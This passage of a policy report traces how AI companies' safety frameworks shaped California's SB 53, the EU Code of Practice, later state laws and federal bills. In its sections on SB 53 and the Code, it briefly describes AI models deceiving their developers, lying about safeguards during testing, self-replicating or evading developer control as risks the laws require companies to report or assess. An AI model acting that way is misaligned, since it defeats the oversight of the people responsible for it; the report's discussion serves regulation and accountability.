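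The bill also left out some of the report's advice from the start. It covered three of the five subjects for disclosure, which were risk management, security and testing, but not data acquisition or a model's effects on society. It did not give outside researchers a safe harbour either.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for the hearing on 16 July, shows how capability thresholds entered the bill. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The committee's staff quoted this disclosure from the working group's report, along with a similar one from OpenAI. The staff argued that a bill focused on testing procedures would miss the thresholds developers used to decide when a model needed safeguards. Wiener agreed that developers should publish their thresholds and what they would do on reaching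 each one.

This is the if-then structure of a responsible scaling policy, and each step from the companies to the bill is documented. A lobbyist may have suggested the change in private, but the documented steps are enough to explain it.

The committee started from the working group's doubts about using computing power alone, but it responded with a revenue threshold, the kind of company-size test the working group had advised against. The $100 million figure probably came from Anthropic, since the committee noted that the company had recently used it in its transparency proposal.

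The audit requirement also came from the committee. Its staff wrote that developers needed independent oversight, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. They delayed the requirement until 2030 because commenters on the working group's draft had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards.

### The September changes

Wiener narrowed the bill on 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these changes to "opposition concerns" in its analysis for 11 September, but does not record who asked for each one. The best available evidence of who asked for them is a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, which the committee printed in its earlier analysis.

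| Change in September | Had the July letter asked for it? |
| --- | --- |
| Independent audits removed | No; the letter was about a version without audits |
| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | No; that version had no figure for penalties |
| Revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | No; it opposed thresholds based on size |
| Attorney General can no longer redefine who is covered | Partly; it wanted limits on this power |
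| "Dangerous capability" folded into "catastrophic risk" | Yes |
| Risks from publicly available information excluded | Yes |
| Existing model documentation accepted as a transparency report | Yes |
| Exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith | Partly; it wanted penalties only for intentional or reckless ones |
| Contractors removed from whistleblower protection | Partly; it objected to classing them as employees |
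| Assessments of internal use sent to the state in confidential summaries, not published | Partly; it wanted less detail in public documents |

The change on contractors went further than the trade groups had asked. They objected to the bill calling contractors employees, because that could confuse contractors' legal status elsewhere, but they suggested a new category of "covered person" that would have protected both contractors and employees. The final text protects only employees. As the committee points out, this leaves out auditors and red-teamers, whom developers hire to attack their models and find weaknesses.

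Wiener did not grant all of the letter's requests. The trade groups wanted at least 60 days to correct violations before paying a penalty. The July amendments had allowed 30 days for a first minor violation, but the September text removed that period. The groups also did not get a flexible deadline for incident reports or a threshold based on a model's risk.

The letter is therefore reasonable evidence of industry influence on the definitions and disclosure rules. It does not explain the loss of the audits or the lower penalty, the two changes that probably weakened the bill most. Somebody may have asked for them in a later letter or a private meeting, but the committee's analysis does not identify anyone.

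### What the law requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must have a frontier AI framework, and they must review it at least once a year.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how much outsiders took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic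 risk from its internal use of its models.

The definition of catastrophic risk combines the threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, with a cause. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and in the incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
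- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The committee connects this list to the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The July version of the list covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The trade groups objected to the word "assist" that month, arguing that existing software could already give such help. The final wording, from September, covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it appears to leave out a human hacker who uses a model as an assistant.

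The law also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, whereas under the July amendments theft alone was enough. Those amendments would also have required developers to report when a model first reached one of its dangerous-capability thresholds, but the final law does not.

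A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if no one has been hurt. This requirement applies when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *What They Are Saying* gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards against weapons work.

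SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

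### How a company's own framework becomes binding

Before SB 53, a developer that broke its published safety policy mainly risked its reputation. Now a large developer that fails to follow its framework violates California law and can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, does not report an incident or makes a prohibited false statement. The law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

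Because the state does not set the content of a company's safety policy, the company chooses its own capability thresholds and what happens when a model reaches them. The state can hold the company to a promise to delay release after a certain test result, but if the company promised only to consider the result, the state can enforce only that.

This arrangement lets companies update their methods as the science changes, without waiting for the legislature. It also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, since a company can break only the promises it has made. The lawyer might reason as the trade groups did in July, when they complained that a published protocol could tie a developer to one safeguard after a better one became available. Public criticism can discourage weak frameworks, but less reliably than a legal minimum would.

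The penalty is also small for the companies it covers. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for a single violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the share is lower for larger companies. Several violations could add up to more. The committee called the final enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047.

### Anthropic's endorsement and the bill's critics

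Anthropic was not among the bill's registered supporters in July, but it was by 11 September. Its letter mentions confidential summaries of risks from internal use, a provision added to the bill only in September, so the company was endorsing the narrower text. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

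Wiener's press release says that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", and the sponsors similarly told legislators that it demanded little compared with what large companies were already doing. They all had a political reason to say so, because it made the bill look reasonable and cheap to comply with. But the bill's duties do correspond to existing company practices, so these statements are strong evidence that its supporters intended to turn those practices into law.

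Anthropic also wrote that the bill implemented "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements. The working group had asked for independent checks on those disclosures as well. The final law keeps some verification through whistleblowers and incident reports, but a developer can comply without letting any outside evaluator examine its models.

The other registered supporters included labour unions, child-safety groups, the University of California and AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research. METR, GovAI and Apollo Research were not on the list. In Wiener's press release, Jessica Newman of Berkeley, who had reviewed the working group's draft, praised the bill for building on companies' voluntary commitments.

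The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that detailed safety plans would divert start-ups' resources to speculative dangers. In its letter, the group also criticized the April bill's $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the July version had already replaced with the threshold of 10^26 operations.

In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and saw no need for special whistleblower rules for one industry. They also quoted the working group to argue against the bill, as the sponsors had done to argue in its favour. The report endorsed no legislation and covered a wide range of issues, so both sides could find support in it.

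The best-documented case that the law is too weak comes from the Assembly committee's July analysis. The committee's staff argued that transparency has value only with a clear standard of accountability, and that safe development would "necessarily require third-party verification". Wiener later removed the audits from the bill, so the final law doesn't meet the staff's standard.

In objecting to the revenue threshold, the trade groups cited DeepSeek, as the working group had, to show that a company does not need large revenues to build a powerful model. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not need a safety framework, a gap that supporters of stricter rules might want to close.

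## Appointed experts and the EU Code of Practice

In California, experts wrote a report and legislators decided how much of it to use, but the European Union asked its experts to write the rules. In September 2024 the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, appointed 13 academics and other specialists to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and nine of them wrote its chapter on safety and security. Two people worked on both the Code and the California report. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, helped draft the Code's transparency rules, and Markus Anderljung, who reviewed the report, helped draft the Code's rules on how companies govern themselves.

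The drafters had plenty of room because the AI Act is brief about models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models and could do large-scale harm. (The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.) Article 55 requires the companies behind these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not mention a safety framework. The closest the Act comes is a recital, or explanatory passage, that gives "risk-management policies" as one example of what companies might put in place. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes this recital. The drafters turned that phrase into a detailed document with risk tiers and rules for holding back a model.

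### How the AI Office chose the drafters

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) invited companies, civil society groups, rights-holders and academics to join a plenary that would comment on each draft. Academics and independent experts could also volunteer to chair one of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. The AI Office would select the chairs for expertise, ability to do the job and independence. It described their main task as synthesising submissions, which understated their role, because participants often wanted opposite things and the chairs had to decide what to write.

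The table lists the drafters of the safety chapter as the Commission described them in a notice of 30 September 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. The last column shows which drafters had co-written a 2023 paper with developers' staff, either the one on dangerous capability evaluations or the one on regulating frontier AI.

| Drafter | Affiliation in 2024 | Earlier posts in the notice | 2023 papers |
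| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matthias Samwald, chair, risk assessment | Medical University of Vienna | None | Neither |
| Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford Internet Institute (PhD) | Neither |
| Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent designer | DeepMind; UK AI Safety Institute | Neither |
| Yoshua Bengio, chair, technical safeguards | Université de Montréal; Mila, a research institute | None | Evaluation paper |
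| Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | KIRA Center, a Berlin nonprofit | None | Neither |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | University of Cambridge (PhD candidate) | UK government adviser; co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute | Neither |
| Marietje Schaake, chair, governance | Stanford University | Member of the European Parliament | Neither |
| Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Center for a New American Security (adjunct) | GovAI; UK Cabinet Office | Both |
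| Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Stanford University (PhD candidate); Harvard's Belfer Center | None | Neither |

The last column is a minimum because it covers only two papers. According to the notice, none of the nine worked for a developer at the time, and only Zacherl had done so before. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, which suggests that experience testing models mattered a good deal.

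The first draft shows some signs of the earlier papers' influence. Its list of dangerous capabilities has close counterparts to eight of the nine in the May 2023 paper, including long-horizon planning, situational awareness and self-replication, and leaves out only political strategy. Bengio and Anderljung had co-written that paper and may well have brought the list to the Code, though by late 2024 anyone working on the subject would have known it. The second draft replaced situational awareness with "self-reasoning" and no longer listed deception as a capability, only as a tendency of models.

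### The rules on conflicts of interest

Chairs and vice-chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity. Applicants had to send a CV and a declaration of any direct or indirect interest in the Code, and the AI Office said it might publish both documents for those it appointed. The drafters later called themselves independent experts "with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

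This was stricter than anything known to have applied to the California report. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led that report, had co-founded an AI company and might have had trouble qualifying for the EU role. But the call did not mention past employment, co-authorship or the funding of an applicant's employer, so the AI Office had to judge whether such ties counted as an "other interest". It evidently did not disqualify Zacherl for his time at DeepMind.

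The chairs were also unpaid, so they did not depend on the Commission for income, but the job took months of regular work, with intensive periods around each draft. Their universities and nonprofits presumably bore most of the cost, which would have favoured people whose employers already cared about the subject.

Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three influential members of the European Parliament also questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise.

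### Three drafts and a final text

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. In each round, the chairs published a draft, heard comments in working-group meetings, collected written feedback for about two weeks, and rewrote the text. They received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft, and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

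Companies that make general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops. The first took place on 23 October, before there was a draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says the companies had their own workshops because the Code mainly addresses them.

The first draft of the Code came out in November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

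| Version | Safety and Security Framework | Risk tiers | External evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | Company describes its risk policies, including when it would stop development or delete a model | "Tiers of severity", at least one of them intolerable without safeguards | "Sufficient" independent testing before release |
| Second draft | Adds a suggested outline, numerical targets and six-monthly reviews | Company justifies its tiers and forecasts when its models will reach each one | Before release, but only for some risks and in some cases |
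| Third draft | Drops the numerical targets; the aim is to keep risks "within acceptable levels" | Deciding whether risks are acceptable becomes a separate commitment | Kept, under the heading of independent external assessors |
| Final text | Must be "state-of-the-art"; reviewed at least every 12 months | Company justifies its tiers and forecasts when it will pass the highest one reached so far | Before release by default, with two exceptions |

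The Framework had the logic of a responsible scaling policy from the start. In the first draft, the chairs explained that if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and that indicators Z would show whether it did. Under that draft, published in November, a company that had met its own conditions for stopping could still have gone ahead by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The chairs removed that option in the second draft, in December, so the company first had to add safeguards and show that they worked. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which weighs benefits against risks, is closer to the November draft.

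*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final procedure as a loop. A company identifies the systemic risks from a model, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable by its own criteria. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the loop before it puts the model on the market, and run lighter tests throughout the model's life at trigger points it has chosen and justified.

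Companies therefore still set their own tiers, as they do under California's SB 53. But a vague framework is riskier for a company under the Code, because it may fall short of the state of the art. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos says that each detailed measure serves a broader commitment, such as keeping risks acceptable, so a company gains less by following the letter of a measure while defeating its purpose. Samwald and colleagues also tell readers to interpret every measure in light of that purpose. The argument depends on the regulator having enough staff, and being willing, to say that a company's framework is not good enough.

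### How external evaluation survived

External evaluation changed more between drafts than the other two concepts. In the first draft, the chairs wanted "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, but they admitted that the industry was immature and asked readers what would make an evaluator suitable.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* narrowed the duty to use outside assessors. A company needed them if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. If it looked in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. The chairs also said what assessors needed, including enough access, time and information, freedom to report results, and protection from retaliation.

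They added boxes to this draft explaining many of the changes they had made.

| Change in the second draft | Reason the chairs gave |
| --- | --- |
| External assessment limited to certain cases | Providers said the field was too young and feared a system of prior approval; others wanted strict, mandatory testing |
| Report on each model due at release, not before | Providers feared that earlier submission would imply a need for approval |
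| Report need not match the document used inside the company | It might lead legal departments to require approval before staff researched risks |
| Company need only disclose whether outsiders have a say in its decisions | Feedback had shown that the first version was unclear |

These boxes are much more helpful than California's references to "opposition concerns". They usually identify a group, such as providers, and sometimes give the argument that persuaded the chairs, but they do not name individual companies.

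The final text again requires outside evaluation by default. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip the evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written-out reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. Even so, the Code goes further than SB 53, which does not require outside evaluation.

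### Company frameworks and evaluators as sources

The passages on frameworks, tiers and external evaluation in the first two drafts do not cite METR, GovAI, Apollo Research or SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. The lack of citations is weak evidence against these groups' influence, because legal texts seldom cite their sources and Anderljung had been GovAI's deputy director.

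The chairs were more open about company practice. In the second draft they added "industry best practice" to their acknowledged influences. They told companies to improve their frameworks by considering similar policies that others had published, and suggested they aim for frameworks as rigorous as those of comparable companies. They also cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had signed in Seoul, as the basis for disclosing outsiders' role in decisions. That kind of provision came from company promises through an international summit, so citing one company's policy would have been less informative.

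METR has since helped companies apply the Code with its *Safety and Security Framework*, a template with sections on cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR based one version on the Code's third draft, then revised it for the final text in August 2025 (METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025)) and again in November. It released the template into the public domain, so companies may copy it word for word. Future similarities between company frameworks may therefore come from METR's reading of the Code rather than from the Code itself.

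The final text also goes beyond what most companies were doing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* singles out the duty to use external evaluators and the duty to publish summaries of frameworks and model reports, at a time when several companies had no framework at all. Other additions get less attention but may prove just as useful:

- A company must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.
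- It must explain how and why it has changed the framework each time, which Zhu found that companies often failed to do.
- Its regular reviews must record any occasion on which it broke its own framework, and why.
- It must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest risk tier its models have reached, and give its assumptions.
- It must appoint somebody, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that its risk processes are adequate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025).

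This list helps the regulator more than the public, who may see only a summary of the framework. SB 53, by contrast, requires companies to publish the full text with redactions.

### Complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting with the German group LobbyControl in spring 2025. The observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* relies on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. Its main finding was that model providers had far better access to the chairs than anyone else. The reported invitation list for the provider workshops included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total.

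The other 350 or so organisations took part in large online meetings. They had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not speak unless they had a slot, and they could respond to speakers only with emojis. The European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants so it could find allies, but did not get one, so its secretary general copied names from the screen. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them only minor changes were possible.

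The Commission's documents confirm that the separate workshops took place. The Commission promised in its call to give the workshop minutes to all plenary participants, and its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* repeated the promise. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the minutes never arrived. If true, this would be a serious failing, because the minutes were meant to make up for the unequal access.

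In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the drafters as "members of civil society" and their rules as overly prescriptive. Google was right that developers were outnumbered, but this mattered less because it could put its case directly to the chairs.

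The investigators also questioned the ties between technology companies and the contractors that supported the AI Office. Wavestone, a consultancy, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works with several big technology companies, had bought a second contractor, Intellera. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Insiders said that the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. A summary can affect what a drafter takes from hundreds of submissions, though nobody has identified a slanted summary.

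Neither the European Commission nor the AI Office replied to the investigators before publication. The Commission had come closest to answering earlier, when it announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

### Complaints about the text

The best evidence that lobbying changed the text concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every company had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked governments, in identical wording, to make assessing it optional. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to a list of risks for potential consideration.

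The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, and the change gave them what they wanted. There was also a legal argument for it, since the AI Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The chairs may have accepted the argument, given in to the pressure, or both. The change moved the mandatory list closer to the concerns of catastrophic risk researchers and further from those of civil rights groups.

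Rights-holders lost more ground. The second draft would have required companies to check third-party datasets for copyright problems, but the third only required "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about the datasets. One person at a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted external evaluation, but far less than they resisted the copyright provisions. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process.

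Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to express "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act, according to *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (ANSA, 2025). *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the American government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter, but to push back against the Code. In June, as drafting neared its end, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving privileged access to a few leading American companies.

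In July, Brando Benifei, one of the critics who had signed the March letter, joined the other co-chair of the Parliament's working group on the Act in welcoming the final text as timely and practical (CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*).

### Who signed, and where the Code stands

A day after the code was published, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not yet decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google and OpenAI then signed, but Meta announced later in July that it would not. Its chief lobbyist had warned months earlier that Meta would not sign unless the text changed significantly, and the company had publicly complained that the requirements went beyond the AI Act.

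By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. No large Chinese developer was on the list. Many of the 28 are small firms whose models probably fall below the threshold for systemic risk, so the safety chapter probably doesn't apply to them. Mistral's signature may matter more than most, because METR had found no published framework from the company, and Mistral has now agreed to write one if it makes a model with systemic risk.

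The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and these powers also cover Meta.

In September 2026 the European Commission still recognised the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. The drafters expected the Code to be used until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. Companies that follow such a standard would be legally presumed to comply, which the Code cannot offer.

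## Later state laws and company-drafted federal bills

After California passed SB 53 in September 2025, other legislatures could copy its text, and companies could lobby for the same law everywhere. New York and Illinois kept most of California's requirements and added some of their own. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law, and Anthropic's staff later turned its plan into a draft bill. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, was among the harshest critics of that draft.

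### What New York and Illinois added

In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) describe the differences between SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as small but meaningful, though they think the convergence between the two laws matters more. One difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), while California allows 15 days in most cases.

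New York also gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write regulations, which could in theory set a higher standard for companies that do the minimum. Bullock, of LawAI, points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only cursorily, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. But Bullock doubts that a New York financial agency could rigorously set a higher standard for software companies in California, for both practical and constitutional reasons.

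Illinois's SB 315 added the annual independent audit that California had removed from SB 53, but gave no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors. The statute requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A company might still want a strict auditor in case somebody sues it after an accident, but Bullock thinks the threat of a lawsuit is too uncertain to rely on. He blames the state's limited capacity for this weakness and thinks the audit section itself is well designed.

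*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. Their shared wording does not prove this, but there is good evidence that OpenAI wanted state laws to match. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position that states should pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard, built on published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that would leave companies facing a patchwork of rules.

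### The Massachusetts proposal

CSIS includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in the emerging consensus on published frameworks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks from their models. That would go well beyond the other states. Illinois audits are annual and, in Lehane's description, verify a company's key disclosures, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could still pass.

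The proposal divided OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both endorsed SB 315 in Illinois. The proposal is close to what Anthropic had asked for in its June framework, but Lehane had warned against this kind of addition in July. Both companies support the California model, so they seem to disagree about how much a state may add to it.

### OpenAI's plan to copy the states and then preempt them

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism". The states first develop a common set of rules. Congress then adopts those rules nationally and, once the federal system is in place, bars the states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the foundation. If Congress adopted these rules, company safety frameworks would have gone from voluntary policy to state law to federal law in about three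 years.

The blueprint would also go further than the state laws by requiring the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

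In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the test would be weakest when it is most needed, because an overloaded agency would miss more deadlines and every missed deadline would let a model through. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. She accepts that there are good reasons not to let one government office censor releases, but argues that liability and disclosure cannot undo a catastrophe.

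Her second objection is that Congress can preempt state law in a single sentence, while the tests and qualified assessors for a federal system may take years to develop. OpenAI's blueprint says that preemption should come with a complete federal framework. But it describes preemption in detail and leaves much of the rest for CAISI to work out, including how to measure recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI). Such work can be slow. Four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

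Khan is most concerned about who will design the measurements. CAISI would write the methods with developers, using data they supply. A law with neutral wording can still favour the industry if companies shape the tests used to determine which models count as dangerous. Khan thinks some of this influence is unavoidable because companies have so much of the expertise. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. She also asks why the government should build a market of private assessors when it could assess roughly five frontier developers itself.

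### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

In the same week as OpenAI's blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Illinois legislature had just passed SB 315, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the timing as probably no coincidence, because the draft greatly expanded Illinois's audit requirement. Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53.

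Obernolte and Trahan then revised the frontier AI parts over seven weeks of comments, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases, and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. Readers can use Bullock's article to compare one adviser's complaints with the resulting bill.

| Bullock's complaint about the June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
| --- | --- |
| For three years, it would preempt any state law "specifically regulating" AI development | Preempts new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
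| Unclear what happens if an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate | Verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department, which can suspend the model |
| Protects only whistleblowers who report violations of federal law | No way for whistleblowers to report violations |

The last entry comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Bullock had reported that Trahan's office might be willing to fix the whistleblower and enforcement problems, so the office was evidently in touch with critics. The match on preemption is weaker evidence of Bullock's influence, because many other groups had opposed the June wording.

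Several organisations probably contributed to the bill. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill incorporated "a lot of the feedback that various stakeholders gave". Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, backed the bill. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, called it the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. None of the organisations said in these statements who proposed a particular clause.

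The bill has two kinds of outside check, as US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out. Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion, must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. (Both tiers also have minimum revenues.)

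The Commerce Department would license these verifiers. They would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licences if models they approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The department would also set minimum requirements for company frameworks, so a vague framework might no longer be enough.

Commerce could also suspend a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

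The bill would let the department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could require fewer than the 10^26 operations that bring a developer under the law, and only Congress could lower that threshold.

AVERI still wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, which was also Khan's objection to OpenAI's plan.

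*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September, developers and advocacy groups were both commenting on a separate Senate bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. The text was unpublished, which made the bill harder for outsiders to follow.

### Anthropic's framework becomes a draft bill

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The operations threshold is the EU's rather than California's. These companies would publish a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions and whether the company had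 redacted too much.

The framework warned that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, it suggested that the government could license or rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. It was less definite about how to block a dangerous model, offering options from direct agency orders to lawsuits. It firmly opposed preempting state law unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

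Anthropic's staff then wrote a bill based on the framework and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

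The table compares the draft with Anthropic's earlier framework and the FRONTIER Act. Details of the draft come from Stanciuc and from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences | Licensed by Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
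| Imminent danger | No set deadline for evaluators to warn the government | Verifier tells Commerce within 72 hours | Evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including agency orders and lawsuits | Commerce issues an order, which the developer can challenge | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
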